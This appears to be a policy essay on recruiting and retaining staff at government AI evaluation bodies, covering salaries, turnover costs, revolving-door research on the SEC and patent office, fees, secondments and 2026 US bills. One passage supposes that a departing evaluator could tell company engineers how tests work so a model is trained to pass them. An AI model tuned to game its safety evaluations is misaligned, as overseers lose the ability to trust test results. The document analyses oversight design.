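CAISI's purpose has changed along with its leaders. When the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. Britain's AISI also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name that year, but it kept its focus on severe risks. Someone who joined the American body in 2024 to restrain dangerous AI development might reasonably have felt that her job had changed more than a British counterpart's.

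CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. If AI researchers value publishing as Stern's biologists seemed to, the halt may have made CAISI's jobs less attractive at the same salary. AISI also keeps much of its research private, but it still publishes some.

ABC News reports that other staff have left CAISI, but gives no names or numbers. It also says that officials recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring CAISI more prominence and money, which could help it recruit. Others fear political interference, which could drive away staff who joined to give impartial technical advice.

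### Temporary posts at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office offers lower salaries than AISI or CAISI but has legal powers that they lack. Its lead scientific adviser post was vacant for a long time. This could be due to slow selection as well as a shortage of willing candidates, so it is unclear how much pay contributed to the delay.

The Commission's 2026 call for about 40 contract agents would add a substantial group of staff, but each could stay for at most six years. Even if the office spread its hiring evenly and everyone stayed the full six years, it would have to replace about seven of the 40 every year. That 17% turnover rate is slightly higher than the rate among the SEC's attorneys, accountants and examiners in 2000.

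If all 40 started in 2027 and stayed as long as they could, they would all leave in 2033. The office could avoid this by staggering its hiring or moving some of them into permanent posts. The time limit may matter less to someone who wants to serve for only a few years than to someone who would have to move a family to Brussels.

The office also has fewer people to choose from, because the EU call is open only to EU citizens, while AISI could hire Davies, an American. The office offers lower pay as well. But its mission is unusual, and a European researcher who cares about enforcing the AI Act may still prefer Brussels, because AISI can only advise companies and ministers.

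### Why the three records can't isolate mission

Pay differs less between AISI and CAISI than almost anything else about them.

| Body | Top advertised technical salary | Resources or hiring | Power over companies | Leadership and status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | $196,000 | About $89 million a year | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | New director; moved closer to the prime minister |
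| CAISI | $197,000 | $10 million a year | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | No permanent director after July |
| EU AI Office | $120,000 | About 40 contract posts planned for 2027 | Can demand documents and impose fines | Enforces the AI Act |

The different recruitment records of AISI and CAISI suggest that salary is not the only factor, since salary alone should have produced similar results. Mission is only one of the other factors. CAISI could not have hired 100 specialists on $10 million a year even if its mission had been just as attractive as AISI's. AISI also recruits in London, where some researchers have less lucrative alternatives than they would in the United States.

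The causes are also linked, because a government that cares about testing AI will probably give its evaluation body more money, better access to ministers and a clearer purpose. The three bodies differ in at least five important ways, so many explanations fit equally well. Including the similar institutes formed by Australia, Canada, Japan and several other countries would help, but their budgets and missions probably vary together too.

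The bodies are also hard to compare because staff choose which one to join. Someone who wants to prevent catastrophes may apply to AISI, while someone who wants to enforce the law may apply to the EU AI Office. If AISI's staff proved more willing to accept low pay, the reason might be the kind of people it attracts rather than anything it does. The bodies' records also leave out people who considered all three and chose a company instead.

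Following one body over time avoids some of these problems. CAISI's budget stayed the same for three years while its mission changed. But company pay and share prices rose sharply over the same period, which would also have drawn people away, so a rise in resignations couldn't be attributed to the change in mission alone.

CAISI could learn more by comparing the candidates who accepted or refused its offers in the months just before and after it stopped publishing reports. Company pay would have changed less over such a short time. The number of offers would be small, though, and the loss of its directors in the same year could also have put candidates off.

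## What turnover does to the quality and independence of oversight

If people will accept government pay for only a few years, an AI evaluation body has to keep replacing them. It loses only a modest amount of working time if it fills empty posts quickly. Protecting its independence is harder, because an evaluator's next employer may be a company whose models she has tested.

### What a short stay costs

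Suppose a body takes four months to fill an empty post, and each recruit does half as much work as an experienced colleague for the first six months. A recruit who stays two years then does 21 months' worth of work over 28 months, counting the vacancy. That is 75% of what the body would get if an experienced person always held the post. A recruit who stays four years does 45 months' worth in 52, or 87%.

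Four months is optimistic for some agencies. One recruit to the US cyber defence agency waited 13 months between her job offer and her first day, so the table also shows the result for a 13-month vacancy.

| Length of stay | Months of full work | Output with a 4-month vacancy | Output with a 13-month vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 56% | 36% |
| 2 years | 21 | 75% | 57% |
| 4 years | 45 | 87% | 74% |
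| 6 years | 69 | 91% | 81% |

With two-year stays and 13-month vacancies, the body's output is 57%. Hiring faster or persuading everyone to stay twice as long could each raise it to about 75%, and hiring faster is probably easier. Fixed terms help because managers know when each person will leave and can recruit a successor in advance. Two-year stays with no vacancies would give 88%, slightly more than four-year stays with a four-month gap.

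The sum leaves out several losses that may matter more. AISI and CAISI depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it helps to have someone who knows which engineer at a company will answer a question honestly. A successor has to earn that engineer's trust again. Evaluators also write much of their own test software. If the only person who understands a tool leaves, her colleagues may not be able to tell whether a surprising result comes from the model or from a fault in the test.

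Security clearances also use up part of a short stay. If a recruit on a two-year term waits nine months for clearance, she has only 15 months left for classified work. And some people are hard to replace even when hiring is fast. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong forum post criticizing a US bill, mentions that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano left CAISI around the same time as its director, Chris Fall, in the summer of 2026.

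Turnover also brings in newcomers who know how companies currently build models. Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that a year is long enough for three generations of frontier models. At that rate, an evaluator who stays for four years will be testing models about 12 generations newer than those she helped to train. Her early access to companies' models will keep some of her knowledge current, but she won't learn from it the new training methods that companies keep secret.

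In the illustration, a two-year recruit must be about 15% more productive than a four-year colleague to get as much done in the same post. Someone who trained frontier models last year could easily manage that, but a new graduate probably couldn't. Short terms therefore make more sense for experienced company researchers than for junior staff the body has to train.

### Bank regulators are staying for less time

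Short stays have become more common among financial regulators, too. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of about 34,000 current and former US banking regulators through their CVs on a professional networking site. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

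The fall is striking because the later group started around the time of the financial crisis, and Lucca and colleagues found that regulators generally leave for private jobs during booms and stay put in bad times. But the fall may be smaller than it appears, since people who started work in the 1980s may have left short jobs from decades earlier off their CVs.

Better-educated regulators left sooner. Education is a crude measure of talent, but this pattern is to be expected if the private sector rewards skill more than government does. Even so, people moved between regulation and the private sector less than half as often as they changed jobs within the private sector, so regulatory agencies were still fairly stable employers.

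### How a future job can affect enforcement

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. An official who hopes to join one of those firms has two opposing incentives. If the firms want her expertise, she can impress them by handling difficult cases well. If they want a friend in government, or dislike people who have caused them trouble, she does better by going easy on them.

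deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, looked for both effects among 336 lawyers at the SEC. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers judged how tough each lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

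SEC lawyers who later joined private firms had won larger damages than their colleagues, in cases that involved damages, but were otherwise no tougher. The difference was clearer among those who went to firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers whose future employer was typical, those whose future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation had won 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

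deHaan and colleagues found some signs of leniency. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who went to specialist firms had been based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or when their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. In both cases, personal influence may have been more valuable to the firm. They found no consistent difference in enforcement between lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms and those who hadn't.

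More capable lawyers may both win tougher penalties and get better job offers, which would produce the main result even if no lawyer changed her behaviour to impress an employer. The researchers adjusted for education and experience, but these capture ability imperfectly. The study also covers only cases that the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have helped it more by never bringing charges, and the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but didn't charge.

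Lucca and colleagues also found in the bank regulators' records that more regulators left for banks during periods of strict enforcement. This counts against the idea that officials routinely trade leniency for jobs, which would predict fewer departures in those periods. They suggest that strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable to banks, which gives regulators an incentive to favour complicated rules over lenient ones. An AI regulator could similarly require elaborate safety documents that only former regulators know how to write.

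### Leniency at the patent office

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally approved 60 of every 100 applications would approve about 68 to 71 of every 100 from her future employer.

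Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners approve more patents for the firms that later hire them just because they admire those firms' work. They looked at other firms with offices in the same ZIP code as the examiner's future employer. If examiners care about where they live, they would want to stay on good terms with those firms too. Examiners granted these firms 6.2% to 11% more patents. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed in government did not.

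The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring most. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners approved weaker applications. The patent office allocates applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners couldn't have produced these results by choosing easy applications. This can happen without an explicit deal, because an examiner may just be reluctant to annoy someone she hopes will hire her.

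These findings are compatible because strictness affects job prospects differently at the two agencies. An SEC lawyer who wins a large penalty from a company shows her skill to the law firms that defend such companies, and a tough SEC brings those firms more clients. A patent examiner who rejects an application disappoints a firm that might hire her. The patent office's letters name both the examiner and the firm, so each knows who the other is. Supervisors also have little time to check examiners' decisions.

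Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, argue that the revolving door's effects depend on context and that the wider debate wrongly treats it as one practice. The contrast between SEC lawyers and patent examiners supports their argument.

### Which incentive applies to AI evaluators

An AI evaluator may have both incentives in the same week. When she looks for dangerous abilities, the hope of a company job should make her try harder. A member of AISI's red team who gets past a model's safeguards in six hours shows AI companies that she can do work they need, while someone who finds nothing shows them very little.

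Deciding what to do about the finding is more like examining patents. An evaluator has to judge whether the ability is dangerous enough to tell ministers or delay a release. The company loses if she is strict, it probably knows who she is, and it may be one of only a few employers that could fully use her skills. She could also be tempted to treat its rivals harshly.

CAISI evaluators have much more money at stake than patent examiners. An experienced examiner earning $104,000 might earn up to $160,000 as a patent attorney. If leniency raised her chance of getting that job by five percentage points, it would be worth at most $2,800 a year to her. For a CAISI evaluator at the top of the pay scale, the same increase in the chance of getting Anthropic's average package would be worth about $54,000 a year. A reputation for finding flaws would be worth as much if it improved her chances equally,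 so the larger pay gap strengthens both the incentive to be lenient and the incentive to find flaws.

At present, the risk of leniency is probably greatest at the EU AI Office, because its staff can impose fines. AISI and CAISI can only report what they find, though a mildly worded report could still help a company. None of the five senior people whose moves from AISI roles attracted attention in 2025 and 2026 went to an AI company, but the pattern may differ for junior staff.

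A body could reduce the danger by having some staff run the tests and others, who don't expect to join an AI company, decide what the results mean. It could also set the threshold for a dangerous result before testing starts, which leaves less room for a favourable interpretation. The staff who judge the results need enough time and technical knowledge to check them properly. The patent office requires a supervisor to review every decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the review as mostly a "rubber stamp".

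### Higher pay and who funds it

Higher pay would reduce turnover and make a future company job less tempting. Doubling the salaries of 100 evaluators paid at CAISI's current top rate would cost $19.7 million a year, about twice the centre's budget. The raise would cut the financial gain from moving to a job at METR's top salary by 64%, but the gain from moving to Anthropic's average package by only 18%. Higher pay would therefore do much more to keep evaluators from leaving for nonprofits than for the companies they test.

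The evidence that special pay keeps specialists is only suggestive, because the SEC's attrition had already fallen before Congress let it match the banking regulators' salaries. The US cyber defence agency's poorly recorded retention payments show how easily such money can go to the wrong people. AISI's technical allowance pays extra for scarce skills without changing the civil service grades, but it helps only if ministers let the total rise with market salaries.

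Fees on AI companies could fund higher salaries without competing with schools and hospitals for tax revenue. An evaluation body with 100 staff on $500,000 each would need $50 million a year in salaries, which is less than three days of Anthropic's staff costs. Congress or the agency also has to change the pay rules, because fees alone don't raise salaries. The US patent office, for example, charges applicants fees but still pays its examiners on the General Schedule.

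A regulator funded by fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them, especially if there are few of them. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the main US bills on AI, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Few companies have done that. A fee fixed in advance by law would be safer than one a company could avoid by refusing to submit its models.

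Another drawback of fees tied to companies' revenue is that they would shrink in a slump, which is when regulators gain the most staff, according to Lucca and colleagues. A reserve built up during good years would let the body hire when skilled people are available.

### Tours of duty and the Tech Force

Some governments have stopped trying to keep technologists for a whole career. The best-known American example is the US Digital Service, which the Obama administration set up in 2014 after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, a health insurance website. It brought in engineers from private companies for limited terms. In January 2025 Donald Trump turned it into the US DOGE Service, the base for his campaign to cut government spending. Engineers who had joined to improve public services were now in an organisation with a very different mission.

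The Trump administration started the US Tech Force in December 2025. The program recruits early-career software and data engineers for two-year terms across the government, and it initially aimed to hire 1,000 people. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, tests and screens applicants, then passes them to other agencies. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had hoped to fill the first group as early as the end of March 2026.

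Recruitment was much slower than that. By May the programme had hired up to 200 people but only 10 had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An OPM spokesperson said agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the programme would reach its goal.

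A shortage of applicants doesn't explain the delay. In a June 2 memo, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including some from other programmes, were available to hire immediately. Agencies weren't used to hiring from a central list, and their personnel staff were confused about which rules applied. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that it took too long to bring in the people OPM had found. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security programme, wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and he was temporarily suspended for it.

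Even so, hiring 500 engineers in 11 months compares well with earlier programmes. The previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, an early-career fellowship, had 70 fellows in its 2024 class, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. But 500 is small next to the almost 20,000 technology workers who left during the current administration's earlier cuts.

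The Tech Force relies on salary as well as mission. It pays $150,000 to $200,000, whereas the Digital Corps starts its fellows in Washington at $86,000. The Tech Force's salaries are 30% to 48% below the bottom of METR's range, $286,000, but an engineer whose alternative is an ordinary software firm may take no pay cut at all. The programme therefore offers little evidence about whether a senior AI researcher would accept an 80% pay cut for two years.

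High starting pay for recruits could cause resentment among existing staff. Tech Force recruits enter at one of the highest grades on the General Schedule, and a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the usual skills and experience for that grade. An evaluation body that paid a visiting company researcher twice as much as her permanent colleagues might lose some of those colleagues and their knowledge of how the body works.

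Temporary staff don't all have to leave. The Digital Corps was meant to lead to permanent jobs, and its largest class yet graduated in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). A House bill would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent posts (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). For an evaluation body, such a route would be an inexpensive way to keep people who discover they like the work. In the earlier illustration, if half of the two-year recruits stayed for four years, average output per post would rise from 75% to about 83%.

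Tours of duty make the revolving door between government and industry part of the job's design. About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, are partners in the Tech Force, partly to reassure applicants that private employers will value their government experience. This is harmless for someone who modernises a benefits website, but more awkward for someone who tests AI models if a partner company developed or invested in one of them.

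### Secondments and outside evaluators

A secondment lets someone work for the government while keeping her job at a company. It can bring in a senior person whom no public salary would attract, and she arrives with current knowledge. The Tech Force uses a similar arrangement for its managers, who take leave from partner companies. In March 2026 the Justice Department approved a plan to let them keep their deferred compensation, which is pay they have been promised but not yet received. Ethics experts are uneasy about the plan, and by May only three or four managers were in the process of joining.

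The conflict of interest would be severe in AI evaluation. Anthropic's equity cost averages about $830,000 per employee a year, so an engineer who kept earning shares at that rate during a two-year secondment would receive about $1.7 million in shares, whose value would depend on the company's success. A finding that delayed its next model or a favourable report on a competitor could lower that value. Secondees could still build test software or train permanent staff, as long as they stayed out of decisions about any company's model. Universities and other government agencies could lend people with fewer conflicts, though fewer of them would have trained a frontier model.

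Governments can also leave much of the testing to outside evaluators, which can pay market salaries. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The developers would pay, but an auditor that depends on them for business has a reason to be lenient, and its staff, too, may want to work for them.

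Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that analysts at credit rating agencies, the private firms that judge whether borrowers can repay, gave higher ratings to companies they later worked for. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of the normal spread in ratings, and a second study found that analysts who made such moves were more accurate overall. This suggests that outside evaluation can work despite some bias, provided someone competent checks it.

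Outside evaluators still need government staff to oversee them. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials would license the evaluators, write rules on their conflicts of interest and review their reports. A government would need fewer specialists than if it ran every test itself, but it would have to compete for them with a new industry of well-paid auditors.

### Divestment and cooling-off rules

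Rules can remove some conflicts of interest without raising pay. A government can require recruits to sell their shares in the companies they will oversee, as Ian Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic when he joined AISI. Divestment costs the government almost nothing, but a recruit can miss out on a fortune if the shares later rise. It also deals only with current holdings, since an evaluator who has sold all her shares can still hope for a job that comes with more.

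Cooling-off rules limit what officials can do after they leave. Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement director, could not appear before the SEC on behalf of his new law firm's clients for a year. But he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes, according to *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, an article by the US watchdog group POGO. A similar rule at CAISI would stop a former evaluator from lobbying her old colleagues, but not from telling a company's engineers how CAISI's tests work. The engineers could use that knowledge to train a model to pass the tests.

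A complete ban on joining a tested company would be more effective but would make recruitment harder. For someone who could earn Anthropic's average package, two years at CAISI's top salary cost about $2.2 million in lost pay. If a ban then made her spend a third year at METR on $503,000, she would lose another $777,000, raising her total loss by 36%. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that cooling-off periods can deter talented people from joining, even though their own results show why governments might want them. Similarly, deHaan and colleagues expect that the SEC would have to pay more if it closed the revolving door.

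A milder rule would take an evaluator off a company's models as soon as she starts discussing a job there. If her organisation tests five companies equally often, she could still do four-fifths of her work. However, the rule relies on her disclosing the talks, so it would miss an evaluator who only hopes for an offer. The patent examiners' leniency towards nearby firms suggests that such hope is enough to affect decisions.

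### Pay and hiring powers in the 2026 US bills

GAAIA, a discussion draft from June 2026, proposed several of these remedies for CAISI. It would have let the centre hire critical technical experts and pay them above the General Schedule, according to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. It would also have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times CAISI's budget, and allowed fees on large AI developers and outside evaluators.

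The FRONTIER Act, which replaced that draft in July, dropped nearly all of this. It gave most of CAISI's intended duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office it created in a single line of the definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill contained no special hiring authority, authorised no money and allowed only very limited fees. This criticism is persuasive because the bill also gave the office a long list of difficult duties.

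Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers over AI companies in all three but don't mention special pay or hiring authority in any of them. Their article focuses on testing and enforcement, so the proposals may still include such provisions. None of the three is law, so job candidates at CAISI can't count on them for a higher salary.

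Staffing powers matter most for the SAFE AI Act. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on outside evaluators, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The government would therefore need many more specialists. These evaluators would work every day beside people who earn several times as much and might offer them a job, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model's release. These conditions look more like those at the patent office than those at the SEC.

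Newly hired staff would struggle to meet the bills' deadlines. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave its new office 180 days to write its main regulations. Under the earlier illustration's assumptions, a recruit who arrived after four months would have done one month's worth of full work by that deadline. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, when the same recruit would have done 11 months' worth. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing quickly, but a regulator that started sooner might not have anyone qualified to do the testing.
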